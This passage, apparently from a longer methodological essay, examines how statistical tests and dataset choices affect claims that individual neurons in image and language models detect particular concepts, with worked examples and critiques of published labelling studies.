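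If the object of study is a network together with a distribution of inputs, neuron 221 can have different labels in "BERT on Quora questions" and "BERT on Wikipedia" without contradiction, because these are different objects. The mistake is to leave the input distribution out of the description.

Image networks have the same problem. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) labelled the neurons of one scene-recognition network twice using Network Dissection, a method for matching neurons to classes (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). Only the probing dataset changed, from ADE20k (19,733 images) to Pascal (10,103 images). Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

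These neurons might respond to both things, but Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the label from one dataset usually scored below the method's threshold on the other. They suspect the cause is differences between the datasets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

They also computed TCAV's concept vectors for 32 concepts on both datasets. The average cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors was only 0.078 (the paper's table gives 0.087), where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Some of the difference between the vectors may be ordinary sampling noise, because vectors from two halves of the same dataset wouldn't match perfectly either.

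Resampling one dataset can't show whether a neuron's label would change with a different dataset. Yan and colleagues ask whether a neuron's label is consistent "across different probing datasets", but they test this by repeatedly redrawing images from the dataset they already have. By that measure, Network Dissection was more stable than CLIP-Dissect, another labelling method. Yet Network Dissection's labels changed for almost half the neurons when Ramaswamy and colleagues switched between Pascal and ADE20k. The two studies used different networks, so their results aren't directly comparable.

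One response is to use more varied data. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its findings may avoid the problem, partly because it studies neurons that help predict one particular next token and partly because its text comes from The Pile, a mixture of many smaller datasets. It concedes that researchers could still misread a neuron if its highest activations occur only in one type of text.

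A mixture of text types is also a population, and its proportions affect the result. Suppose a unit is active on 40% of a class's tokens in legal documents and 2% in novels (invented numbers). The overall share is 21% if the two kinds of text supply equal numbers of the class's tokens, and 5.8% if novels supply nine in ten. Reporting the two shares separately would be more informative.

Newer work finds similar gaps for sparse autoencoder features. People often interpret these from the activation examples on Neuronpedia, a public website. *From Input to Output* (2026) instead inserts candidate tokens into short, controlled templates and measures which ones activate a feature. For one feature, the strongest token was "endforeach", a programming keyword that appeared in none of the available examples. For another, the templates revealed a pattern of words for location in several languages,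 including Italian, Arabic and Thai. According to the paper, these tokens may well occur in the underlying corpus and are only missing from the examples an interpreter sees. Templates can test tokens that are rare in ordinary text, but a feature that is active in a template may behave differently in a real document.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. That is sensible for studying what the network learned, but less so for predicting how it will behave in a hospital whose images look different. In either case, we should state which collection the result comes from, as in "active on 24% of class A images from this collection". We should also state whether the activation threshold was set on the same collection, because a top-5% threshold changes when the other images change.

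### Tokens, pixels and the design effect

Even with a well-defined source, the number of data points can greatly overstate the amount of evidence. Suppose we estimate how often a neuron is active on Spanish text by recording it on 10,000 tokens from 50 documents. If the neuron responds to food and one document is a recipe, hundreds of that document's tokens may activate it together. We drew documents at random, not individual tokens, so the document is the *sampling unit*. For the same reason, the sampling unit for pixels is usually the image.

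Let $r$ be the correlation between two observations from the same document. Suppose a neuron is active on 5% of tokens and $r = 0.1$. If a given token activates the neuron, another token in the same document has a 14.5% chance of activating it, instead of 5%.

Now take $k$ documents with $m$ tokens each, so that $n = km$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single observation. Each document's total has a variance of $m\sigma^2$ from the tokens themselves, plus $m(m-1)r\sigma^2$ from all the pairs. Adding up the documents and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

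$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)r\bigr]$$

The first factor is the usual formula for independent observations. The bracket is the *design effect*, and dividing $n$ by it gives the number of independent observations that would provide the same precision.

For 10,000 tokens from 50 documents, $m$ is 200. With $r = 0.1$ the design effect is $1 + 199 \times 0.1 = 20.9$, so the 10,000 tokens give about as much information as 480 independent ones. The true standard error is about 4.6 times the one we get by treating the tokens as independent.

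Longer documents add little information. However many tokens we take from these 50 documents, they are never worth more than $k/r = 500$ independent tokens, but 10,000 tokens from 500 documents would be worth about 3,400. Pixels are an extreme case because each image has so many. Fifty images of 100 × 100 pixels contain 500,000 pixels, but at the same correlation they are also worth only about 500 independent pixels.

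This helps us judge how much to worry about the language neurons in the previous section. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens and $r$ were 0.1, the 100 million tokens per language that Tang and colleagues used would be equivalent to about a million independent ones, which is plenty. Under the same assumptions, the 100,000 tokens per language in the overlap method would be equivalent to about 1,000. A neuron's share near 50% would then have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, instead of the 0.16 it would have if all the tokens were independent.

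The correlation differs between units, so it has to be estimated for each one. There is good evidence, though, that a network's activity on tokens from the same text can have a lot in common. One researcher recorded the activity in layer 10 of R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on over 10,000 tokens from its answers to 50 exam questions, then trained a simple classifier to tell which of the 50 responses a token came from. On tokens it hadn't seen, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time, when guessing would give 2%. The researcher found this suspiciously high, but a different type of classifier still reached 65%.

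The demonstration used the whole layer, so it doesn't measure $r$ for any single neuron. It is a more direct warning for anyone who finds a direction by training a classifier. Suppose the classifier is trained to predict whether the model's final answer will be correct. Every token in a response has the same label, so the classifier could learn to recognise the 50 responses. If tokens from each response appear in both the training and test data, such a classifier will seem to have found a direction for correctness. The test data should therefore consist of whole responses that were left out of training.

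Images can also come in clusters. Suppose the 50 images of class A in our invented example are ten bursts of five photographs, each taken within a few seconds, and $r$ within a burst is 0.5. The design effect is then 3, so the 50 images carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the standard error of the 0.24 rises from 0.06 to about 0.10. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model for clustered counts, the p-value rises more than 1,000-fold, from 5 in a million to roughly 6 in 1,000, which is still below 0.05.

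There are several ways to deal with clusters:

- **Use one value per document.** We calculate the share of active tokens in each document and treat the 50 shares as 50 observations. This is simple and hard to get wrong, but it gives a short document as much weight as a long one, so it estimates the average over documents instead of the average over tokens.
- **Use clustered standard errors.** These keep the average over tokens but measure its error from the differences between documents. If document $j$ has $m_j$ tokens, of which $y_j$ are active, and $\hat{p}$ is the overall share, then

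$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{k}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(y_j - m_j\hat{p}\right)^2}$$

- **Resample whole documents.** We draw 50 documents at random from the 50 we have, allowing repeats, recalculate the share, and do this thousands of times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. This also works for measures without a convenient formula, such as the entropy used to find language neurons.

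The second and third methods tend to underestimate the error when there are few documents, and neither works with a single document.

The researcher behind the 50-response demonstration also used the one-value approach in another project, to test whether two measurements tended to rise and fall together. There were 20 responses, each with between 1,000 and 40,000 pairs of measurements. The researcher calculated one correlation per response, and 18 of the 20 were positive. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4 times in 10,000. Pooling all the pairs could have made weak evidence look strong. For example, if the correlation were positive in 11 responses and negative in 9, the split would be close to even, but with 10,000 pairs in each response, it could look like 110,000 pieces of evidence against 90,000.

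The design effect can be smaller when we compare two classes that occur in the same documents, such as nouns and verbs. If a neuron is unusually active throughout one document, its share rises for both classes, and the increase partly cancels out in the difference. Comparisons between languages don't have this advantage, because a document is usually in just one language. We then have to compare different sets of documents, so the number of documents matters far more than the number of tokens.

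## How the standard tests work on activation counts and values

This section assumes that the inputs are independent, because we can turn each document or burst of photographs into a single observation. Some tests use only whether the unit was active on each input, and others use the activation value. The two kinds have different null hypotheses, and for class A their p-values differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

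### The z-test and Pearson's chi-squared test

The *two-proportion z-test* compares the share of class A images that activate the neuron, 12/50, with the share of all other images that do, 2,488/49,950. Its null hypothesis is that the two shares are equal in the population. If they are, the best estimate of the common share is 2,500/50,000, or 0.05, and we can divide the observed difference by its standard error:

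$$z = \frac{0.24 - 0.0498}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 \times (1/50 + 1/49{,}950)}} \approx 6.17$$

If the null hypothesis is true and there is enough data, $z$ approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance of a value of 6.17 or more is then about 3.5 in 10 billion.

*Pearson's chi-squared test* starts from the four cells of the table for class A. Its null hypothesis is that being active and belonging to the class are independent. The expected count in a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of images. For active images of class A this is 2,500 × 50 / 50,000 = 2.5. The test adds up the squared gaps between the observed counts $O$ and the expected counts $E$:

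$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E} \approx 36.1 + 1.9 + 0.04 + 0.002 \approx 38.04$$

This is the square of 6.17. For a two-by-two table, the two tests are the same, except that chi-squared counts deviations in both directions, which doubles the p-value. The chi-squared test also works for larger tables, such as active or not against four parts of speech. A small p-value then means that at least one class differs from the rest, but doesn't show which one.

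The exact binomial calculation gives a p-value of 5 in a million for class A, about 14,000 times the result of the z-test. The results differ this much because the expected count is low. Under the null hypothesis, the number of active images out of 50 has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.54. This number can't go below zero, so its distribution has a longer tail on the right. The normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation is symmetric, so it puts about 5% of its probability below zero and far too little at 12 and above.

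The normal curve's error grows quickly further along the tail. The chance of 6 or more active images is 3.8%, but the normal curve gives 1.2%, which is too low by a factor of about three. For 12 or more images, it is too low by a factor of 14,000. A *continuity correction*, which uses 11.5 instead of 12 because the normal curve is continuous, only raises the estimate to about 3 in a billion.

### The rule of five

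Textbooks usually recommend the chi-squared test for a two-by-two table only if every expected count is at least 5. Class A doesn't meet this rule because it has an expected count of 2.5. At a base rate of 5%, a class needs at least 100 images to meet it.

Statisticians have long criticised this rule. Camilli and Hopkins (1979), in *Testing for Association in 2 x 2 Contingency Tables with Very Small Sample Sizes*, reported that research had already shown it to be unnecessarily restrictive. William Cochran, whose name is attached to the rule, had himself noted that 5 was arbitrary, a point raised in connection with Campbell's *Chi-Squared and Fisher-Irwin Tests of Two-by-Two Tables* (2007).

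For class A, the critics are right if the cut-off is 0.05. The one-sided z-test rejects at 6 or more active images, as the binomial test does, so it has the same false-positive rate. But at a cut-off of one in a million, the z-test rejects at 10 or more active images, which happens by chance about 160 times in a million. Even a class of 100 images, which just passes the rule, has a real false-positive rate of about 37 in a million at that cut-off. So the rule of five is too strict for a single test at 0.05 and too lenient for testing half a million pairs of neurons and classes, which needs very small cut-offs.

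### The likelihood-ratio test

Researchers who count words met this problem long before those who count active neurons. *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) points out that words rarer than one in 50,000 make up 20% to 30% of typical English newswire text. For such words, the normal approximation can fail completely. If we expect 0.1 occurrences of a word in 100 words of text, the chance of seeing it at least once is 0.095, but the normal approximation gives 0.0022. If we expect 0.01 occurrences, the approximation is wrong by a factor of about 4 × 10²⁰.

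Dunning recommended the *likelihood-ratio test*, which has the same null hypothesis as Pearson's test. It compares how probable the observed counts are if the class and the other inputs each have their own rate with how probable they are if everything has one common rate. The statistic is twice the logarithm of that ratio, which simplifies to

$$G^2 = 2\sum O \ln\frac{O}{E}$$

For large samples, $G^2$ has the same reference distribution as Pearson's statistic, but it can approach that distribution at much smaller sample sizes. Dunning simulated a sample of 100 against one of 10,000, with a true rate of 1% in both. The p-values from $G^2$ stayed accurate down to about one in a million, while Pearson's were far off. Comparing class A with the rest of the dataset is similar, and gives a $G^2$ of 20.7. The one-sided p-value is 2.6 in a million, about half the exact value.

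Sources disagree about whether $G^2$ is better than Pearson's test for sparse tables. *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* (Moore, 2004) quotes a standard textbook by Alan Agresti, which cites studies finding that Pearson's test is valid with smaller samples and sparser tables than $G^2$ is.

Which test is more accurate depends on the cut-off. Suppose we run two-sided tests at 0.05 on a class of 50 images unrelated to the neuron. The neuron has a 7.7% chance of being active on none of them. When that happens, the likelihood-ratio test ($G^2$) rejects, with a p-value of 0.02, and Pearson's test doesn't. The real false-positive rates are about 9% for the likelihood-ratio test and 4% for Pearson's. Far out in the upper tail, where class A is, the p-value from $G^2$ is off by a factor of two and the one from Pearson's test by a factor of thousands.

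### Fisher's exact test

*Fisher's exact test* avoids the approximation altogether. Its null hypothesis is again independence, but it takes the class count and the number of active images as given. If independence holds, the 50 class A labels are equally likely to be on any 50 of the 50,000 images, of which 2,500 are active. The probability that exactly $k$ of them are on active images is

$$P(k) = \binom{2{,}500}{k}\binom{47{,}500}{50-k} \Big/ \binom{50{,}000}{50}$$

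Summing this from $k = 12$ to $k = 50$ gives 4.9 in a million. The binomial calculation gives almost the same answer, but it treats the 5% as a known rate independent of the class. This makes little difference for class A, which has 0.1% of the images. The common class has a fifth of the images, so it raises the base rate we compare it with. Its binomial p-value is about 0.004, while Fisher's is 0.0013.

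Here are the one-sided p-values for the three invented classes:

| | Class A | Class B | Common class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active images expected | 2.5 | 0.25 | 500 |
| Active images observed | 12 | 2 | 560 |
| z-test | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00016 | 0.0010 |
| Likelihood-ratio test | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.009 | 0.0012 |
| Fisher's exact test | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.023 | 0.0013 |

The z-test and Fisher's test give nearly the same p-value for the common class, but for class B the z-test's p-value is about 140 times too small. As a result, class B ranks ahead of the common class under the z-test and well behind it under Fisher's test.

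Fisher's test is no longer too slow for large tables. Moore computed it for a corpus of 500,000 English-French sentence pairs, which contained over 19 million word pairs that occurred together more often than chance predicts. On a 2004 computer, the analysis took 66.7 minutes with Fisher's test and 57.4 with likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratios tracked the exact p-values closely overall, but at one cut-off they underestimated the share of chance findings by a factor of about eight.

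A more serious objection is that few studies fix both the row and column totals in advance. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake, in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, prefer tests that don't treat both as fixed, because these also keep to the stated false-positive rate and generally have more power in small and moderate samples. The objection matters little under a top-5% rule, which fixes the number of active images at 2,500 for every neuron. It matters more if the threshold is a fixed value such as zero, because the number of active images then depends on which images are in the sample.

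### The t-test and analysis of variance

Calling a neuron active or not throws away how strongly it responded. A *t-test* keeps this information by comparing the average activation inside the class, $\bar{a}_C$, with the average outside it:

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_C - \bar{a}_{\neg C}}{s\sqrt{1/n_C + 1/n_{\neg C}}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of activations within the two groups, and the $n$'s are the numbers of images. The null hypothesis is that the two population means are equal. This version assumes that the two groups have the same spread, but Welch's version drops that assumption by using each group's own standard deviation. *Analysis of variance* extends the ordinary t-test to many classes. It divides the variation between class means by the variation within classes, and its null hypothesis is that all class means are equal.

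These p-values are accurate if activations are roughly normally distributed, or if each class has enough images for its average activation to be. Activations are often far from normal. Many networks replace negative values with zero, so a neuron's activation can be exactly zero on most images, with a long tail of high values on the rest.

Suppose a neuron is at zero on 95% of images, its activations on the other 5% follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 (invented numbers), and it has nothing to do with a class of 50 images. A one-sided t-test at 0.05 then has an actual false-positive rate of about 7%, which many researchers would tolerate. At a cut-off of one in a million, the actual rate is about 1 in 1,000, because a few strongly activating images can raise the average of all 50.

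Welch's version has a different problem with the same neuron. If none of the 50 images activates it, which happens 7.7% of the time, the class has a standard deviation of zero. The class average then adds no uncertainty to the test, and the result is a $t$ of about −36, with a p-value that most software would print as 0. Larger classes help, but slowly. The average over 50 images has a skewness of about 1.3 (a normal distribution has 0), and reducing this to 0.1 would take roughly 9,000 images.

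### The Mann-Whitney test and AUC

The *Mann-Whitney test* replaces activations with their ranks, so an extremely high activation counts only as the highest. We compare every image in the class with every image outside it and count the pairs in which the class image has the higher activation, with a tie counting as half. This total is called $U$. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives AUC, the chance that a random image from the class beats a random image from outside it:

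$$\text{AUC} = \frac{U}{n_C \, n_{\neg C}}$$

The test and AUC are therefore two uses of the same number. AUC is the effect size, and the p-value measures how surprising that AUC would be if activations had the same distribution inside and outside the class. (INVERT, a method for labelling neurons, uses the test in this way.)

Ranking solves the problem of long tails but not the problem of zeros. Suppose the example neuron is at zero on the 95% of images where it isn't active, and that class A's active images are neither stronger nor weaker than other active images. Then

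$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{A}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{not A})}{2} \approx 0.595$$

This looks close to chance, although class A activates the neuron at 4.8 times the base rate. Even if class A's 12 active images were the 12 strongest in the whole dataset, AUC would rise only to 0.601, because the class's other 38 images are tied with most of the dataset.

Ties also affect the p-value. The simplest normal approximation for $U$ assumes no ties and gives $z = 2.3$ for class A, with a p-value of 0.01. Correcting the variance for the 47,500 tied images gives $z = 6.2$, almost exactly the result of the two-proportion z-test. With this many zeros, the ranks mostly reflect whether each image was active, so the Mann-Whitney test, like the z-test, is unreliable when expected counts are low. The corrected p-value is again thousands of times too small.

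The null hypothesis is also about whole distributions, so rejecting it doesn't necessarily mean the class has a higher average. Suppose a neuron is active on 2% of a class with an average strength of 10 when active, and on 5% of other images with an average strength of 1. The class has four times the mean activation of the other images (0.2 against 0.05), but its AUC is below 0.5. With enough data, a t-test and a Mann-Whitney test would both reject, but in opposite directions. Both results are correct, because the t-test compares means and the Mann-Whitney test compares how often a random image from one group has a higher activation than a random image from the other.

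### Permutation tests

A permutation test computes a measure, such as the difference in mean activation, with the real labels and compares it with the values from many random shuffles of the labels. This gives a valid p-value for whichever measure we choose. The test doesn't assume a particular distribution shape, so it remains valid when the activations include zeros or have long tails. Fisher's exact test is the special case in which the measure is the number of active images in the class and we count every possible shuffle instead of a random selection.

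The null hypothesis is that activations inside and outside the class come from the same distribution, even when the measure is a difference in means. If the class has the same mean but a different spread, the null hypothesis is false and the test isn't guaranteed to reject at the stated rate.

Many people calculate the p-value incorrectly. If $b$ of $m$ random shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the obvious answer is $b/m$. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why it should be

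$$p = \frac{b + 1}{m + 1}$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the real labelling is equivalent to one more shuffle. Ignoring ties, its result is equally likely to take any of the $m + 1$ positions when ranked with the $m$ shuffled results, so the chance that $b$ or fewer shuffles beat it is $(b+1)/(m+1)$. With 20 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, using $b/m$ as the p-value gives a false-positive rate of 2/21, or 9.5%, because the test rejects the null hypothesis whenever at most one shuffle beats the real labelling.

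With 1,000 shuffles, the false positive rate at 0.05 is only 5.1%, but $b/m$ can still be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth consider testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene matters, about 30 will get a p-value of zero and stay significant however strictly we correct for the number of tests. Testing 512 neurons against 1,000 classes in the same way would produce about 500 zeros, again with no real effects.

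Adding one solves this, but it also means that 1,000 shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/1,001. Reaching the 5 in a million of class A would take at least 200,000 shuffles, and a stable estimate would take millions. For counts, Fisher's test gives the answer directly. (If random shuffles can repeat, the formula is slightly too cautious. This only matters when few distinct shuffles exist, as with two groups of five.)

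### Selecting part-of-speech neurons with a chi-squared test

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) used Pearson's test to find neurons that help a language model predict particular parts of speech. They studied the 32 feed-forward layers of Llama-3-8B, each with 14,336 neurons. Their inputs were 4,800 unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus. The next word was a noun in 2,000 of them, a verb in 2,000, an adjective in 500 and an adverb in 300. To avoid ambiguous cases, they kept a sentence only if another model, GPT-4o-mini, continued it ten times with the same part of speech as the original.

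They used half of the sentences to select neurons:

1. For each sentence, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the predicted next word, using a method called *integrated gradients*. It adds up the effects on the prediction as the neuron's activation rises in small steps from zero to its actual value. They marked the top 5% of neurons in each layer, about 700.
2. In each layer, they took the 100 neurons marked most often for each part of speech. Many neurons were on more than one of these lists, so this produced 6,623 candidates instead of 12,800.
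3. For each candidate, they counted its marks for each part of speech, ran a chi-squared test on the four counts, and kept the 5,228 neurons with a p-value below 0.05.

They then used the other half of the sentences to train and test a classifier for each layer. Given only which of the selected neurons were marked, a linear classifier identified the part of speech of the next word in 84% of test sentences on average, and in 91% for the last layer. Always guessing "noun" would be right about 42% of the time. Switching off all 5,228 neurons changed the part of speech of the model's predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons.

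As a group, these neurons carry information about parts of speech, but the chi-squared test gives weaker evidence about each individual neuron. Low expected counts are unlikely to be the reason. Half of the adverb class is 150 sentences, so a neuron marked on 5% of sentences has an expected adverb count of 7.5, and most candidates were probably marked more often than that.

One problem is the choice of test. Saki Norouzi and colleagues tried both a test of independence, which uses the sentences where the neuron was marked and those where it wasn't, and a *goodness-of-fit* test, which uses only the marked ones. They call the two "fundamentally different", but in this setting one is a multiple of the other. If a neuron is marked on a share $s$ of all sentences, then

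$$\chi^2_{\text{fit}} = (1 - s)\,\chi^2_{\text{independence}}$$

The goodness-of-fit test treats the marked sentences as draws from an unlimited supply, even when a neuron is marked on most of the available sentences. For a neuron marked on 80% of sentences, an independence statistic of 20 (p = 0.0002) becomes a goodness-of-fit statistic of 4 (p = 0.26). The researchers chose the goodness-of-fit test because it selected fewer neurons without reducing the classifier's accuracy. In the last layer, it kept 97 of 202 candidates, whereas the independence test kept 177. It dropped the neurons marked most often because it had inflated their p-values.

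A bigger problem has the opposite effect. The candidates were chosen using the same counts that were then tested, so 0.05 is no longer the false-positive rate. Suppose no neuron in a layer responded to parts of speech and each was marked on a random 5% of sentences. The average neuron would be marked on 7.5 of the 150 adverb sentences, but each of the top 100 out of 14,336 would be marked on at least 15. By a rough calculation, about three-quarters of those 100 would pass the goodness-of-fit test at 0.05. The effect is much weaker for nouns and verbs, which have 1,000 sentences each. It is probably weaker for adverbs too in the real data, since the overlap between lists suggests that many candidates were marked often for every part of speech.

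A neuron can also pass the test without being very specialised. For example, a neuron marked on 37% of verb sentences, 29% of noun sentences and 33% of the rest would pass with a p-value of about 0.02. Saki Norouzi and colleagues describe some of their neurons as "highly specialized", a claim that a p-value alone can't support.

The switching-off experiment doesn't settle this either, because its control group was random neurons from each layer, most of which rarely contribute much to any prediction. A more informative control would be neurons that were marked just as often but failed the chi-squared test, as 1,395 candidates did. Choosing the candidates on one half of the sentences and running the chi-squared test on the other half, which went unused, could also have fixed the selection problem.

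## Which null hypothesis is worth rejecting

The tests in the previous section mostly share one null hypothesis, that the neuron and the class are unrelated. Someone who calls a neuron a snowy mountain detector is claiming much more than some relation to snowy mountains, so rejecting this hypothesis may do little to support the label. Researchers have at least four null hypotheses to choose from:

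| Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports |
| --- | --- |
| The unit responds equally to the class and to everything else | There is a difference of some size |
| The difference is no larger than a stated minimum | The difference is large enough to matter |
| A network with random weights does just as well | Training contributed to the result |
| The neurons are exchangeable | This neuron stands out from the other neurons |

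### No difference between classes

Suppose a neuron is active on 5.0% of 100,000 noun tokens and 5.3% of 100,000 verb tokens, and all the tokens are independent (invented numbers). A two-proportion z-test gives a p-value of about 0.002. With the same percentages, the p-value would be 0.34 for 10,000 tokens of each kind and about 10⁻²¹ for a million of each, even though the difference is 0.3 percentage points in all three cases.

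The hypothesis of exactly no difference is also hard to believe from the start. Nouns and verbs differ in length, in position and in the words around them. If a unit's activation depends even slightly on any of these, its two rates will differ slightly. With enough independent data, we should therefore expect to reject this hypothesis for almost every unit and class, and a small p-value may only mean that the dataset was large.

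### The Concept Induction studies

A null hypothesis of no difference can also be too weak in small datasets. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, trained an image network to recognise ten kinds of scene and then labelled the 64 neurons in one of its last layers:

1. For each neuron, they collected the images with at least 80% of its maximum activation and those with at most 20%.
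2. A logic-based method called *Concept Induction* searched about 2 million classes from Wikipedia for a description that fitted the high-activation images but not the low-activation ones.
3. They searched Google Images for each label and "confirmed" the label if at least 80% of the resulting images activated the neuron. They used four-fifths of the images for this.
4. On the remaining fifth, they ran a Mann-Whitney test of whether activations differed between these *target* images and the images they had found for other labels.

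Because the last step uses new images, these p-values don't have the selection problem of the part-of-speech study. Of 20 confirmed labels, 19 passed at 0.05. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) then applied the same procedure to labels from two other sources. All 8 confirmed labels from CLIP-Dissect passed, as did 25 of 27 from GPT-4. Since 52 of the 55 labels passed, the test can't do much to separate good labels from mediocre ones.

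*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) repeated the procedure with a different network and dataset, and 29 of 32 confirmed neurons passed. These are five of the 32, with the share of held-out images that activated each neuron:

| Neuron and label | Target images | Other images | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47, crosswalk | 95% | 23% | < 0.00001 |
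| 0, snowy mountain | 95% | 53% | < 0.00001 |
| 43, skyscraper | 100% | 67% | < 0.00001 |
| 18, city | 80% | 71% | 0.004 |
| 40, plant | 70% | 52% | 0.13 |

Each label had only about 20 held-out target images, so these small p-values don't come from huge samples. The neurons do respond differently to their target images, but most also respond to many other images. Learning that neuron 0 is active multiplies the odds that the image shows a snowy mountain by only 95/53, or 1.8. For the crosswalk neuron the factor is 4.1, and for the city neuron it is 1.1.

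The percentages make some neurons look worse than they are, because "active" seems to mean any activation above zero. The 2023 study gives the threshold as 80% of a neuron's maximum, but this contradicts its own figures. For its crosswalk neuron, 80% of the maximum is 8.72. If 91% of the target images had reached this threshold, their average activation would be at least 7.9, but the study reports 4.17. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) lists the same percentages under activation above zero, which fits the averages.

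A higher threshold could therefore separate the classes better. In the 2026 study, neuron 0's activation averages 5.58 on snowy mountains and 1.22 on other images, and its z-score implies an AUC of about 0.9. The city neuron's AUC is only about 0.7. I would accept "snowy mountain" as a rough description of strong activations in neuron 0, but "city" looks like a poor label despite its p-value of 0.004. Gale and colleagues recommend signal-detection measures for judging selectivity, and either AUC or the two activation rates would be more informative here than the p-value.

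Dalal and colleagues tried to deal with non-target activation in the error-margin study, but they confused two conditional probabilities. The neuron labelled "buffet" exceeds 20% of its maximum activation on 12.4% of images without a buffet. They conclude that if the neuron passes this threshold, it has detected a buffet and is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is P(active | not buffet), and the chance of being wrong is P(not buffet | active). If one image in 100 showed a buffet and the neuron passed the threshold on all such images, about 92% of its detections would be wrong.

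### Minimum-effect tests

One solution is to put the size of the effect into the null hypothesis. In a *minimum-effect test*, we choose the smallest difference that would matter, $\delta$, and test the hypothesis that the true difference is no larger than this. For two observed shares $\hat{p}_1$ and $\hat{p}_2$, the test statistic becomes

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_2 - \delta}{\text{SE}}$$

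where SE is the standard error of the difference. For the verbs and nouns, the difference is 0.3 percentage points and the standard error about 0.1. With a minimum of 1 point, $z$ is about −7, so there is no evidence that the difference is large enough to matter. More data would not change this unless the estimated difference itself grew.

The minimum can also be a ratio. Suppose we say that the example neuron responds to a class only if it is active on more than 10% of the class's images, which is twice the base rate. An exact binomial calculation then gives very different results from Fisher's test of no relation:

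| | Class A | Class B | Common class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(active \| class) | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.056 |
| p-value, unrelated to the class | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.023 | 0.0013 |
| p-value, active on at most 10% | 0.003 | 0.08 | > 0.99 |

All three classes pass the ordinary test at 0.05, but only class A passes the minimum-effect test. The common class fails because the neuron's response to it is too weak, and class B fails because five images are too few to show that the true rate is above 10%.

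A stricter null hypothesis makes real effects harder to detect. If the neuron's true rate on class A were 0.24, the ordinary test would detect the effect about 99% of the time with 50 images, but the minimum-effect test only 79% of the time. Requiring three times the base rate would raise class A's p-value to 0.06.

For the Concept Induction neurons, we might require the rate on target images to be at least 25 percentage points higher than the rate on other images. If we treat the rate on other images as known, since it is estimated from many more images, the crosswalk neuron passes easily (p ≈ 0.00001) and the snowy mountain neuron barely passes (p ≈ 0.046). The city neuron is far from passing, because its observed difference is only 9 points.

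The minimum effect depends on what the label is for, so no formula can supply it. Someone who wants to use a neuron as an alarm needs a much bigger effect than someone looking for neurons to study further. We also have to set the minimum before seeing the results, or we could pick whichever value lets a favourite neuron pass. Reporting a confidence interval lets readers who disagree with our minimum apply their own.

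### Equivalence tests and non-significant results

Researchers sometimes want to show that a unit does *not* respond to a class, but a p-value above 0.05 can't show this. In the 2026 Concept Induction study, the plant neuron's result was not significant (p = 0.13), although the neuron was active on 70% of plant images and 52% of the others. The city neuron's result was significant with a smaller difference. The plant neuron's AUC is about 0.59, but with 20 plant images the data are consistent with values from roughly 0.47 to 0.72, so the neuron may barely respond to plants or may respond fairly well.

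An *equivalence test* reverses the hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least $\delta$ in either direction, so rejecting it is evidence that the difference is smaller than $\delta$. The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one to show that the difference is below $\delta$ and the other to show that it is above $-\delta$. Both tests reject at the 0.05 level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. For the verbs and nouns, that interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.46 percentage points. With $\delta$ at 1 point, we can conclude that the two rates are practically the same, even though the difference was significant in the ordinary test.

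Suppose the example neuron is active on 3 of another class's 50 images. This is 6%, close to the base rate, and the ordinary p-value is 0.46. But if the true rate were 10%, twice the base rate, we would still see 3 or fewer active images 25% of the time, so we can't rule out that rate. To rule it out at the 0.05 level, we would need at most one active image in 50. With fewer than 29 images, even zero active images wouldn't be enough.

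Dalal and colleagues needed a one-sided version of this test in their error-margin study. They estimated how often each neuron is active on non-target images from Google, and wanted to show that the rate was *no higher* on images from another collection, ADE20K. They tested a null hypothesis of no difference against the alternative that the rate was lower on ADE20K, and rejected it in 72 of 132 comparisons. The other 60 are ambiguous because the ADE20K rate could be equal, which would support the claim, or higher, which would contradict it. For example, at a threshold of 20% of its maximum, the crosswalk neuron was active on 6.8% of non-target images from Google but 16.4% of those from ADE20K. Testing the null hypothesis that the ADE20K rate is higher by at least some stated amount would have separated equal rates from higher ones.

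### Number-selective units

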